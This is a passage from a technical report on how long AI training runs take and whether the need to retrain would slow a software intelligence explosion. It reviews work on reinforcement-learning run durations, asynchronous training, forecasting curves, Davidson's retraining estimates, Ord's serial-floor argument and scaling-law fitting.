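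Growing a large model from a smaller trained one partly avoids this problem. In *Stacking Your Transformers*, Du and colleagues (2024) trained a small model briefly, stacked copies of its layers to make a deeper one, and continued training. Their 7-billion-parameter model needed 194 billion tokens to reach the loss that an ordinary run reached with 300 billion, which is about a third fewer steps at the same batch size. This saving is useful but far from the tenfold reductions that very rapid retraining would need. The larger model also has to keep the basic design of the smaller one.

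Distillation trains a new model, the student, to imitate the outputs of an existing one, the teacher, which can have a different architecture. In *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation*, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) removed parts of a 15-billion-parameter model and used distillation to recover the lost performance. They made models of 8 billion and 4 billion parameters this way, each with up to 40 times fewer training tokens than training from scratch. Training all three models took only 1.8 times less compute than training each from scratch, because the largest still needed a full training run.

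*Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge et al., 2025) found a similar dependence on the teacher. When a teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size, but ordinary training is generally better if the developer has to train a teacher for a single student. Distillation is therefore a quick way to make a cheaper version of a capable model, and cheaper automated researchers would be valuable in themselves. It helps much less when a developer wants a model more capable than any it has.

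## Why reinforcement-learning runs take time and how well short ones forecast long ones

A developer can also make an existing model more capable with reinforcement learning, without pretraining a new one. These runs usually need fewer chips than pretraining, but they can last for weeks because the model generates its training data one token at a time.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, ran each step of training roughly as follows:

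1. The model receives 48 maths problems and writes 16 solutions to each, which makes 768 rollouts.
2. A program checks the final answers and scores each rollout +1 or −1.
3. The training program compares each score with the average for the same problem. It adjusts the parameters to make the better solutions more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. The updated model starts on the next problems.

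As in pretraining, each update in reinforcement learning starts from the result of the last one. But in pretraining the text already exists, so chips can process all the tokens of a passage at once. In a rollout the model generates the text, and each token depends on the ones before it, so a solution of 12,000 tokens takes 12,000 passes through the model, one after another. A developer with more chips can generate more rollouts at the same time. Splitting the work for each token across several chips also speeds up a single rollout somewhat, until latency prevents further gains.

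Generation takes up most of the time in many runs. For an 8-billion-parameter model in *CantoneseLLM v2* (2026), a typical step took 462 seconds, including 373 seconds of generation. If the trainer waits for the whole batch, the slowest rollout determines the length of the step. Rollouts from a larger model in the same project averaged about 3,700 tokens, but a few ran to the limit of 16,384 and took up most of the time. Developers can't simply discard these long rollouts because, according to *DORA* (2026), the longest ones contain the most useful reasoning.

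Scoring a maths answer takes almost no time, but other tasks need slow tools and tests. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) describes reinforcement learning on software repairs, where each attempt could last up to 1,200 seconds. A training step took 1,597 seconds on average for a 14-billion-parameter model and 2,353 seconds for a 32-billion-parameter one. *ANCORA* (2026) describes training a model on tasks with a formal verifier, where long generations and waiting for the verifier took up most of the time late in training.

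### Lengthening the task from minutes to a day

If the trainer waits for every rollout, a run with K updates lasts

K × (L/v + t_tools + t_update),

where L is the number of tokens in the slowest rollout, v is the number of tokens the model writes per second, and the other two terms are the time for tools and tests and the time for the update itself. The table assumes 100 tokens per second, 30 seconds per update and 1,000 updates.

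| Task | Tokens in the slowest rollout | Tools and tests | One step | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problem | 12,000 | None | 2.5 minutes | 1.7 days |
| Short coding task | 100,000 | 10 minutes | 27 minutes | 19 days |
| Longer project | 1 million | 30 minutes | 3.3 hours | 137 days |
| Task that takes the model a day | 4.3 million | 12 hours | 24 hours | 2.7 years |

The million tokens in the third row come from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, which gives that figure as a reasonable guess for how much OpenAI's o3 wrote on tasks that take people about an hour and a half. If the number of tokens grows in proportion to the time a person needs, an eight-hour task takes about 5 million, so the last row is roughly a working day's task. Newer models may need fewer tokens.

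Faster generation shortens only part of a run. At 1,000 tokens per second, the run in the third row still takes 33 days, about a quarter of the original time, because the tools are as slow as before. Reducing the number of updates helps more. A run of 100 updates would take a tenth of the time in every row, and some published runs are that short. A developer could also divide a long task into pieces and score each one separately, but the model would then get less practice at completing whole projects.

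### Training on outdated rollouts

In asynchronous training, some chips generate rollouts continuously while others update the model. The trainer no longer waits for the slowest rollout, but some rollouts it uses come from an older version of the model. The usual measure of this lag, or staleness, is the number of model updates between generating a token and training on it.

If a developer allows a lag of at most k updates, the trainer can make up to k updates while the model generates one rollout, so the waiting time per update falls to about 1/k of the time a rollout takes. With k = 8, the four runs in the table would take about 8 hours, 2.3 days, 17 days and 125 days. The developer would need enough chips to work on about eight batches at once. Extra chips can shorten a reinforcement-learning run, but only as far as the model can learn from old rollouts.

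Khatri and colleagues found that a limit of eight updates worked best and that four worked about as well. Their system sends new parameters to the generating chips in the middle of a rollout, and the chips use them to generate the rest. It reached about the same final performance as a method that alternated between generating and training, but used much less compute because fewer chips were idle.

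Larger lags do more harm. The trainer usually weights an old rollout by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it. *Asynchronous LLM Post-Training* (2026) shows that these weights can become very large when rollouts are old, which makes the updates noisier. *KnitTrans* (2026) compares two systems with the same settings. The system whose average lag was about one update longer also received lower rewards, though a single comparison can't show how general this is.

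A developer can discard rollouts that are too old, but this wastes the work of generating them. In *Asynchronous On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), which studies a related training method, a limit of four updates meant discarding about a third of the rollouts. Raising the limit from six to eight increased throughput by 11.4% but allowed older rollouts into training. Long rollouts are the oldest when they arrive, so a strict limit mostly removes long ones, which may be the most useful for training.

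*Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) divides the lag into what builds up while the model is writing and what builds up while a finished rollout waits for the trainer. Better scheduling can remove most of the waiting. The rest depends on the length of the task, so asynchronous training helps least when rollouts are longest. Most of the evidence that a small lag is harmless comes from short tasks. For example, *Adaptive Scheduling Pipeline for Multi-Instance Asynchronous Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports no visible loss at a lag of about 3.3 updates, but its test ran for only 30 updates on maze puzzles. *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that most large-scale systems still waited for the whole batch as of July 2026.

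### How long published runs took

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that training R1-Zero, which learned to reason by reinforcement learning alone, took about 198 hours on 512 chips, and training R1 took about 80 hours on the same number. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, trained their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model with reinforcement learning for about five days, then continued the best run for another 21 days. Smaller research projects with published durations include *Anti-Length Shift* (2026), which trained models to reason more briefly, *Glasseek* (2026), which trained a search agent, and *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026).

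| Source | Parameters | Chips | Duration | Chip-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ettinger and colleagues, continued run | 32 billion | 224 | 21 days | 113,000 |
| *DeepSeek-R1*, R1-Zero | 660 billion | 512 | 8.3 days | 101,000 |
| Khatri and colleagues, medium-sized run | 8 billion | 80 | 8.3 days | 16,000 |
| *Anti-Length Shift* | 32 billion | 64 | 10 days | 15,000 |
| *Anti-Length Shift* | 1.5 billion | 16 | 7 days | 2,700 |
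| *Glasseek* | 9 billion | 32 | 2 days | 1,500 |
| *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* | 4 or 9 billion | 6 | 1 day | 120 to 140 |

The last column is only a rough comparison because the chips differ. Even so, compute varies almost a thousandfold, while duration varies only about twentyfold. Teams with more chips mostly used them to train larger models or to train on more rollouts, and did not finish sooner.

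The Olmo runs show that reinforcement learning can take a long time relative to the computing it uses. The main pretraining of the 32-billion-parameter model took about 45 days and nearly a million chip-hours. The 21-day continuation of reinforcement learning took nearly half as long but used only about 12% as many chip-hours. In the team's reinforcement learning, rollouts averaged 14,628 tokens, and the chips that updated the model spent 75% of their time waiting for them.

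Reinforcement learning's share of total compute differs widely between projects. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists 763 chip-hours for a reinforcement-learning run of 40 updates and about 25,000 for its main phase of continued pretraining. For CantoneseLLM v2, reinforcement learning on checkable problems used 1,697 chip-hours, while the other training it lists used only 327. Khatri and colleagues put R1-Zero's reinforcement learning at 3.75% of its pretraining compute. The amount of compute used for reinforcement learning has grown quickly at the largest developers, and Khatri and colleagues cite a more than tenfold increase between OpenAI's o1 and o3.

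### Forecasting the end of a run

If researchers could tell early how a run will end, they would not have to finish every run to compare two methods. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 chip-hours looking for a way to do this. They measured the share of held-out maths problems that a model solved as training went on, and fitted an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀)/(1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

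R₀ is the share solved at the start and C is the compute used so far. A is the ceiling, the share the model would solve after unlimited training. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B determines how steeply the curve rises.

The researchers first tested individual design choices in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 chip-hours, then compared variants of the combined recipe in runs of 16,000 chip-hours. The largest run used 100,000 chip-hours. The usual set-up had 80 chips, 64 for generating and 16 for training. With that set-up, the smallest runs would last under two days and the largest would last 52 days.

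Curves fitted to the first 8,000 chip-hours of the medium-sized runs were used to forecast the next 8,000. For the largest run, the curve was fitted up to 50,000 chip-hours and extended to 100,000, and for a bigger model, it was fitted up to 16,000 and extended to 45,000. The results closely followed all three forecasts. Their accuracy depended on the type of curve used. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining loss, was also fitted to the first half of the largest run. It predicted that the model would eventually solve every problem, but the model levelled off at about 65%.

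These forecasts were easier than the amounts of compute suggest. By the fitted curve, the largest run had already made 93% of its total gain at the halfway point, and the second half could add at most about three percentage points. A forecast of no further improvement would have been close. The bigger model had at most six points left to gain. The study is good evidence that researchers can estimate the ceiling once a run has begun to level off. It is less clear whether they can do so while the curve is still steep, when a forecast would save the most time.

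#### What changed the ceiling and what changed the speed

Some choices that raised the ceiling also made early progress slower, so short runs could give the wrong ranking.

| Set-up | Ceiling (A) | Chip-hours to half the gain (C_mid) |
|---|---|---|
| Combined recipe, 768 rollouts per batch | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| Batches of 2,048 | 0.645 | 10,909 |
| Longer rollouts, up to about 32,000 tokens | 0.645 | 11,272 |
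| Larger model | 0.710 | 4,242 |

According to the fitted curves, the standard recipe had reached 70% of its eventual gain at 4,000 chip-hours, while the large-batch version had reached only 15%. A researcher who stopped both runs there and compared their scores would have chosen the worse method. Fitting curves can prevent this mistake, but only if the runs continue long enough to show where scores level off.

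Khatri and colleagues found that two other changes to the initial recipe raised the ceiling. One was a different formula for turning scores into parameter updates. The other was a more precise number format in the model's last layer, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The way of averaging over rollouts, the scaling of the scores, the choice of which problems to repeat and penalties for long answers mainly affected speed.

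This division isn't strict, however. The study's summary lists dropping problems the model had mastered among the choices that affect speed, but doing so raised the ceiling in the first round of tests. When the researchers removed one component at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly moved outside the 0.02 margin of error. Even the number format made little difference in those tests, though it helped again on the larger model. A small experiment can therefore reveal a change's value in one recipe and miss it in another.

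### Later tests

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, tested the method on two runs of a 14-billion-parameter model. They fitted the S-curve to the first 200 updates, then continued the runs to the 350th, which nearly doubled the compute. They also fitted a simpler formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount.

Both formulas fitted the first 200 updates almost equally well, so nobody could have told from those updates which run would level off. After that, the run trained only on maths stayed closer to the formula without a ceiling, while the run trained on maths and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. The forecasts were reliable for maths tests but erratic for coding and planning. This is only a partial replication, but the test was harder, because Khatri and colleagues had mainly forecast performance on problems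 like those in training, while Cheng and colleagues included other kinds of task, which developers also care about.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, had the same difficulty with the ceiling. They tested 36 combinations of pretraining on chess games and reinforcement learning on chess puzzles, using small models. Most runs ended before levelling off, so they used the formula without a ceiling. A model's pretraining loss predicted how well it would do after a given amount of reinforcement learning. Models with more pretraining also improved faster, and the same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter model trained on maths. A test on last year's base model may therefore understate how much a method would help the next one.

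Outside language models, *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) reports accurate forecasts over a hundredfold increase in compute in two video games. Elo ratings, which rank players by their results against each other, were much easier to predict than average game scores.

### What is still hard to forecast

All these formulas assume that training stays stable. Khatri and colleagues' version of an older DeepSeek recipe broke down after about 6,000 chip-hours, well beyond the length of their shortest tests. Training usually became unstable when 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the length limit, which gives researchers one warning sign. Rewards are also noisy. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that language models forecast reward curves better than curve-fitting does, but that no method reliably identified failing runs in advance.

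Another gap is tasks with many rounds of tool use, which Khatri and colleagues left to future work after studying maths and some coding. These tasks have the slowest rollouts, so a reliable short test would save the most time on them.

Gains can also appear late. If all 16 attempts at a problem fail, they all get the same score and the model learns nothing from them. At a success rate of 0.1%, a group of 16 contains at least one success only 1.6% of the time. The curve can therefore stay flat for a long time, then rise quickly once successes are common enough to learn from. Shen and colleagues cite earlier work that found such sudden jumps on some problems and complete failure on others, two outcomes that look the same early in training.

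Long tasks make this worse because each update takes longer. With day-long rollouts and a lag of up to eight updates, a developer gets eight updates a day. The first 200 updates would take 25 days, and that many were too few for Cheng and colleagues to tell whether their runs would level off.

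## Estimating how much retraining slows accelerating progress

Training time matters more as research speeds up. If researchers need a year to develop the methods for a new model, a three-month training run takes up a fifth of the time between models. If automated researchers need only a month, the same run takes up three-quarters of it.

In Forethought's report on a software intelligence explosion, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate accelerating progress with a toy model that leaves out training. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and the first two papers make the software efficient enough to run two researchers on the same chips. The next doubling takes three papers because the easiest ideas are gone, but two researchers can write three papers in a month and a half. If each doubling needs 1.5 times as many papers as the last and has twice as many researchers to write them,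 it takes three-quarters as long. The doublings then take 2 months, 1.5 months, 1.125 months and so on, which add up to 8 months. In the toy model, software therefore improves without limit by the end of month 8. A real explosion would stop before its equivalent date, but the date is convenient for comparing faster and slower explosions.

### One extra doubling to halve the training time

The toy model assumes that every paper improves the researchers at once. In Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note, Davidson estimates what happens when the developer has to train a new model first. His simplest method has four steps:

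1. Estimate N, the number of times software must double before the pace of software progress doubles. Davidson's median is about 5, but he thinks N could be as low as 2 or higher than 10.
2. Assume that the developer halves its training time whenever the pace doubles, so that training doesn't take up a growing share of the time between models.
3. Pay for the shorter run with one doubling of efficiency, which could otherwise have gone into a better model.
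4. Add that doubling to N. The pace now doubles after 6 doublings of software instead of 5, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

In an aggressive scenario, the pace doubles every time software doubles, and retraining raises N from 1 to 2. The developer then has to use half of its software progress to shorten training runs, compared with a sixth in the median case.

Summing the doubling times, as in the toy model, converts these numbers into dates. If the first doubling takes a month and each later one takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before, all the doublings together take 1/(1 − 2^(−1/N)) months.

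| N without retraining | N with retraining | Total time without retraining | Total time with retraining | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |
| 2 | 3 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 42% |
| 5 | 6 | 7.7 months | 9.2 months | 19% |
| 10 | 11 | 14.9 months | 16.4 months | 10% |

The delay is about 1.4 months in every row, so it is proportionally largest for the explosions that would otherwise be fastest. By this method, retraining doesn't stop any of the explosions.

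#### Where the median of five comes from

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) calculates N from two other parameters, r and p. It counts software as having doubled when a change helps research as much as running twice as many copies of the AI would. r is the number of times software doubles when the total research effort so far doubles. p captures the benefit of extra labour, so that doubling the number of researchers multiplies the pace by 2^p.

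When software doubles, the amount of AI labour doubles too, which multiplies the pace by 2^p. But the remaining improvements are harder to find, which divides the pace by 2^(p/r). Combining the two effects gives

N = 1/(p × (1 − 1/r)).

With p = 0.3 and r = 2.5, N is 5.6, which Davidson and Houlden round to about five.

That value of r is higher than their best estimate, a median of 1.2, at which N is 20. To get 1.2, they start from computer vision, where training efficiency doubled 1.4 times for each doubling in the number of researchers. They raise this figure to allow for better capabilities and post-training, then lower it because the stock of chips is fixed and because returns probably worsen over time. They chose 2.5 as typical of the cases in which progress accelerates, which requires r to be above 1. However, the median r in those cases is about 1.9, which makes N about 7. Acceleration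 would then be slower at first, and one extra doubling would add only 14% to it.

Another problem makes the estimated slowdown too small. N counts doublings of software, but the developer shortens a run by giving up training efficiency. Davidson and Houlden assume that software has recently doubled every three months and training efficiency every six, because a more capable model is worth more to research than twice as many copies of the old one. By those figures, giving up one doubling of training efficiency means giving up about two doublings of software. N would rise from 5 to 7, and the increase in the table's third row would be 37% instead of 19%.

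Davidson and Houlden also ran a simulation that drew the parameters at random from wide ranges. They estimated a 57% chance of at least three years of AI progress within one year if the developer has to retrain, and 56% if it doesn't. For ten years of progress in one year, the chances were 19% and 17%. Retraining seems to help slightly, partly because the developer can lengthen its runs again when progress slows, as it eventually does in every simulated case. Longer runs produce better models, which reduces the slowdown. The simulation may also understate how much retraining slows progress. As the paper describes it, retraining changes only how quickly the doublings speed up, so the doubling used to shorten runs still counts as progress.

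### Starting with a long run

Davidson's two spreadsheet models drop the extra-doubling method's assumption that developers have been shortening their training runs all along. In both, a developer has just spent 100 days and 10²⁹ operations training the first AI system that can do all of the developer's AI research. By then, algorithmic efficiency is doubling roughly every month, about ten times as fast as in early 2025.

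Without retraining, the developer uses all the chips from that run for research, and every discovery immediately makes the AI researchers more productive. This would be realistic for discoveries such as better prompts, better tools or ways to run the model with less compute. With retraining, half of the chips do research and the other half train the existing model further, always with the latest algorithms. The researchers' productivity rises in proportion to the total effective compute used to train the model.

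Retraining slows progress at first. After 60 days, each new operation is worth four of the original ones, but total effective compute is only 1.6 times the original because most of it still comes from the first 100 days. The total reaches 2.5 times the original after 100 days and 13 times after 200.

The table gives the time until software would improve without limit. The initial doubling time is how long software would take to double if the amount of AI labour stayed the same.

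| N | Initial doubling time | No retraining | Retraining after a 100-day run | Retraining after a 30-day run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 1.4 months | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 1.2 months | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 1.1 months | 3 months | 10 months | Not given |
| 1.5 | 0.5 months | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the explosion take 3 to 3.5 times as long after a 100-day training run and 2 to 2.5 times as long after a 30-day run. Davidson concludes that an explosion is unlikely to finish within ten months unless runs have already become much shorter or developers can improve their AI researchers a lot without retraining. With a 100-day run, only the most extreme row in the table gives a time clearly under ten months.

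Some of this slowdown may come from having less compute for research, rather than from waiting for training to finish. The developer that retrains has half as many chips for research, and in these models halving the chips halves the rate of improvement. That alone could double the time to reach any given level of software. This limit on total compute would remain even if training were instantaneous. It is unclear how much of the gap it explains, because Davidson also gives both models the same initial doubling time.

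Some of the spreadsheet's other assumptions favor the developer. For example, the developer can add every new algorithm to a model already in training, although a change of architecture usually requires a fresh start. Ege Erdil made a version in which each new model starts from scratch, but Davidson's note doesn't report its results. A rough calculation suggests how much this could matter. Suppose the developer starts a new model on day 60, using half its chips and algorithms that are four times as efficient. The new model needs 50 days to catch up with the original and 125 days, until day 185, to reach 2.5 times the original's effective compute. With continuous training, the old model reaches that level on day 100. Starting from scratch slows the developer less later on, when algorithms have improved so much that the compute in the old model is hardly worth keeping.

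### Why the two methods disagree

The estimates of a 20% increase and a threefold increase differ mainly because they assume different run lengths at the point when AI systems take over the research. Under the extra-doubling rule, a tenfold rise in the pace of progress would already have cut a 100-day run to 10 days. The spreadsheets start with progress at about that pace but with a run that still takes 100 days. When Davidson shortened the first run to 30 days, the results moved towards those of the simpler method.

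Shortening a training run from 100 days to 10 on the same chips uses up a tenfold gain in training efficiency. In the extra-doubling method, the developer uses up this gain gradually, before AI systems do all the research. A developer taken by surprise would still need the tenfold gain before switching to 10-day runs, because the new model would have to beat one trained for 100 days.

Davidson therefore expects retraining to matter more if automation arrives suddenly. By late 2026 there was some evidence that it was arriving in stages. Capabilities progress at Anthropic had doubled, according to METR, well before AI systems could do all of the company's research, which should have given the company a reason to shorten its runs. But the share of Anthropic's research that AI systems did with little supervision had jumped within five months, so research could become much more automated during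 a developer's nine-month run.

The 30-day column is probably the best guide of the three, because the model of Sevilla and colleagues recommends 33-day runs when algorithms improve ten times as fast as in 2025. If developers follow that model even roughly, they will have stopped doing 100-day runs by then, but they may not have shortened their runs to 10 days.

### If runs can't get any shorter

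None of these calculations includes a serial floor. Under the extra-doubling method, the developer can halve the length of its training runs any number of times. In the spreadsheets, training is continuous, so discoveries start to improve the model without waiting for a new run.

Eth and Davidson consider training time one of the two main obstacles to a software intelligence explosion, along with the limited compute for experiments. Their reply depends on runs that keep getting shorter. Suppose the first run lasts a time T and each later run takes k times as long as the one before, where k is less than 1. However many runs there are, they take less than

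T + kT + k²T + ... = T/(1 − k).

If the first run takes two months and k is 0.9, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If k is 0.75, they fit into 8 months. Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay a software intelligence explosion rather than prevent it, provided that, after shortening its runs, the developer has enough efficiency gains left to keep research accelerating. They put the chance of such an explosion at 30% to 60% if AI systems automate AI research, the stock of chips is fixed and people don't intervene.

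A serial floor breaks this argument. If every generation of models takes at least a time t, then n generations take at least n × t, so no more than T/t generations fit into a period T. If each generation is m times as capable as the last, capability can grow by a factor of at most

m^(T/t).

If m stays constant, this is exponential growth at a steady rate. For progress to keep accelerating, each generation would have to bring a larger proportional improvement than the one before. Even then, capability can't become infinite by any date, because only a finite number of finite improvements can happen before it.

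For example, if the first run takes 60 days and k = 0.75, the first nine runs take 222 days in total, and the ninth takes 6 days. With no minimum run length, infinitely many more runs would fit into the 18 days left before the 240-day limit. With a minimum of 5 days, only three more fit.

Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, proves a general version of this result. He defines the generation time as the time it takes to go once around the feedback loop. Capability can grow without limit by a fixed date only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the improvements add up to an infinite one. Generation times that shrink towards zero can still have an infinite total. For example, if the nth generation takes 1/n years, the total (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ...) eventually exceeds any number of years, whereas if it takes 1/2ⁿ years, the total is one year.

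Larger improvements can't compensate for generation times that shrink too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, each generation multiplies capability A by 2^A, which is extremely fast, but generation times of 1/n still rule out infinite growth by any fixed date. In another, the nth generation adds only 1/n to capability, but takes 1/n^1.01. Capability then becomes infinite by a fixed date, because these slightly shorter times have a finite sum. Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero, so he expects growth to accelerate for a while and then settle into a fast exponential, before software runs out of room to improve.

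A minimum training time prevents progress from becoming infinite in a finite time, but it still allows very fast progress over a finite range. Davidson and Houlden estimate that effective compute for training has recently grown about tenfold a year. If each generation took 30 days and had ten times the effective compute of the last, a year would bring about twelve years of progress at the recent rate. They also estimate that software could improve by between 6 and 16 factors of ten after full automation. At one factor of ten per 30-day generation, a developer would achieve all of that improvement in 6 to 16 months. With 90-day generations, it would take one and a half to four years. The minimum training time doesn't determine whether researchers could find a tenfold improvement every month on fixed chips.

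*Twenty Years from RSI to Takeoff* forecasts much slower progress, with industrial growth making the loop of building the next model 1,000 times faster only by about 2050. It says AI systems could invent a more efficient way of learning at any time before then.

### Research during a run and improvements without one

Davidson treats research and training as consecutive steps but notes that in practice they overlap. While one model trains, researchers can prepare the methods for the next. Overlapping them saves the most time when research and training take about equally long. If each takes a month, a developer that overlaps them gets a new model every month instead of every two months.

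With enough chips, a developer could also train several models at once. For example, it could start a 30-day run every ten days, so that three were always in progress and a better model arrived every ten days. With a fixed stock of chips, each run would get only a third of the compute. A discovery would still take at least 30 days to benefit the AI researchers, because a whole run would have to finish first. Ord models this kind of case with an equation in which the pace of progress depends on how capable the AI was one generation time earlier. Progress can accelerate under this equation, but with a fixed delay it can't become infinite in a finite time.

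In a comment on Ord's article in Forethought's newsletter, a reader proposed replacing the single line of models with a population of competing lineages that diversify and recombine. Each generation might then improve more, since some lineages would get further than others. But each lineage would still have to wait for its own training runs, and all of them would share the same chips.

Another weak point in the extra-doubling method is Davidson's assumption that a run with half the compute takes half the time. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an explosion much more if developers can't spread training over enough chips. Measurements by Bergsma and colleagues imply that halving the time close to the serial floor requires nearly two doublings of efficiency, even before these are converted into doublings of software.

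Developers could avoid more of the wait by improving the AI researchers without training a new model. Neither of Davidson's methods for estimating the delay includes this, and he thinks it could allow a very fast explosion. One such improvement is making inference use less compute. In Davidson and Houlden's model, 30 times as many researchers raise the pace of software progress by a factor of 2.8, and researchers who think 30 times as fast raise it by a factor of 5.5. By the same formulas, if running the AI took a tenth of the compute, the pace would double if the developer ran ten times as many copies, and roughly triple if each copy could think ten times as fast. A gain of that size during a 100-day run would make up for much of the delay in the spreadsheets.

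Post-training and scaffolding can also improve models without a new pretraining run. Eth and Davidson cite an analysis in which single innovations of this kind often improved a model in a particular domain as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and occasionally as much as a 100-fold increase. They also cite an informal estimate by Anthropic that post-training improvements were worth a threefold increase in training compute each year, about the same as better training algorithms. If that is right, roughly half of the progress doesn't have to wait for pretraining, though some of that half still has to wait for reinforcement learning, which can take weeks.

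Such improvements may not continue for long on the same model. Davidson and Houlden think returns might diminish steeply while the base model stays fixed. Ord considers an agent that repeatedly redesigns its own scaffolding, with each cycle perhaps taking only seconds. He expects it to make some progress and then stall unless the model changes too. These improvements could therefore keep research accelerating between training runs, but probably couldn't replace the runs. How much they need to achieve depends on how long the runs take, and Ord suggests requiring frontier developers to report their generation times for both pretraining and reinforcement learning.

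## Predicting a large model's loss from small runs

Small runs can shorten the research cycle only if they show what would happen in a large model. They are best at predicting pretraining loss, a model's average error at predicting the next token, because it falls smoothly as models and datasets grow. Researchers describe this decline with a scaling law, a fitted formula that relates loss to model size, data or compute.

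### Fitting a scaling law

A forecast usually takes five steps:

1. Choose a ladder of model sizes, such as 4, 8, 17 and 34 million parameters, and several amounts of training data for each size.
2. Tune the hyperparameters, which are settings chosen before training, such as the batch size and the learning rate (how far each update moves the parameters). Researchers train each model many times with different settings and keep the lowest loss.
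3. Fit the formula below to those lowest losses.
4. Train a model several times larger than any in the fit, and compare its loss with the forecast.
5. If the forecast was close, extend the formula to a much larger model.

For a model with p parameters and d training tokens, the usual formula is

loss = e + a/p^x + b/d^y.

The constant e is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data because text isn't perfectly predictable. The term a/p^x is the extra loss from a finite model, and b/d^y is the extra loss from finite data. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) popularized this formula.

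With a fixed compute budget, a larger model gets less data. The best model size under the formula grows as compute to the power y/(x + y). If x and y are equal, this exponent is 0.5, and a developer should enlarge the model and the dataset at the same rate.

Researchers need to vary model size and the amount of training data separately. If the two always rise together, the fit can't separate their effects on loss. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, trained about 1,900 models with 5 million to 77 million parameters. Ladders (series of small runs) that varied size and data independently gave better forecasts than ladders built on fixed ratios of data to parameters in 97.3% of comparisons. Of 24 published ladders, 13 failed their test for separating the two effects, most by a modest margin. The separation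 matters to a developer that wants to shorten a run by training a smaller model on more data.

### How a small error can reverse a ranking

A simplified fit is easy to do by hand. Suppose every model gets 20 tokens per parameter and x equals y. The two fractions then merge, and the formula becomes loss = e + k/p^x. Models of design A reach losses of 3.80, 3.20 and 2.80 at 10, 40 and 160 million parameters.

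The loss falls by 0.60 over the first fourfold increase in size and by 0.40 over the next. The part of the loss above e therefore shrinks by a factor of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5 with each fourfold increase, which makes x about 0.29. At 160 million parameters, that part is 0.40/(1.5 − 1) = 0.80, so e is 2.00. A model with 640 million parameters should reach a loss of 2.00 + 0.80/1.5 = 2.53.

Suppose the researchers tuned the largest model slightly less well and measured 2.81 instead of 2.80. The same calculation then gives an e of 2.09. Design B's true e is 2.00, and its loss above 2.00 is 5% higher than design A's, so it is a little worse at every size.

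| Parameters | Design A, true loss | Design A, fit with the error | Design B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 2.800 | 2.810 | 2.840 |
| 640 million | 2.533 | 2.557 | 2.560 |
| 2.6 billion | 2.356 | 2.392 | 2.373 |
| 164 billion | 2.105 | 2.170 | 2.111 |

An error of 0.01 in one measurement has caused an error of 0.09 in e. Design A still looks better at 640 million parameters but worse at 2.6 billion. At 164 billion, its forecast loss is too high by 0.065, about twelve times the real difference between the designs. At sizes far beyond those measured, the other terms are so small that researchers are mostly comparing two estimates of e.

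Real ladders have more points but the same problem. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, took four published ladders and searched for formulas that fit the data at least as well as the one the standard procedure returns. They extended each formula to 300 times the largest amount of compute in the ladder. The most optimistic and most pessimistic formulas differed by a factor of 14 to 146 in the compute needed to reach a given loss. Some of this range comes from fitting software that stops before it finds the best fit, but in an example with artificial data, two fits within 1% of the best possible still differed by a factor of 75. These comparisons use the most extreme formulas that fit the data, so a typical forecast should be more accurate.

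### The conflict between two scaling laws

The two most influential scaling laws led to contradictory advice for developers. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss follows simple power laws, some spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. They advised developers to use most of any additional compute to increase model size. For ten times the compute, they recommended a model 5.5 times as large and 1.8 times as much data. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models.

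Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and concluded that when compute grows tenfold, model size and training data should each grow about 3.2-fold. They tested this with a larger model, Chinchilla, which used as much compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but had 70 billion parameters instead of 280 billion and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tests.

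Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, explained why the laws disagreed. They reproduced the Kaplan result with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters, then changed the method step by step. The table shows how the exponent for the best model size changed on one of their two datasets.

| Method | Exponent |
|---|---|
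| Reproduction of the Kaplan method | 0.84 |
| Counting the computation in the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
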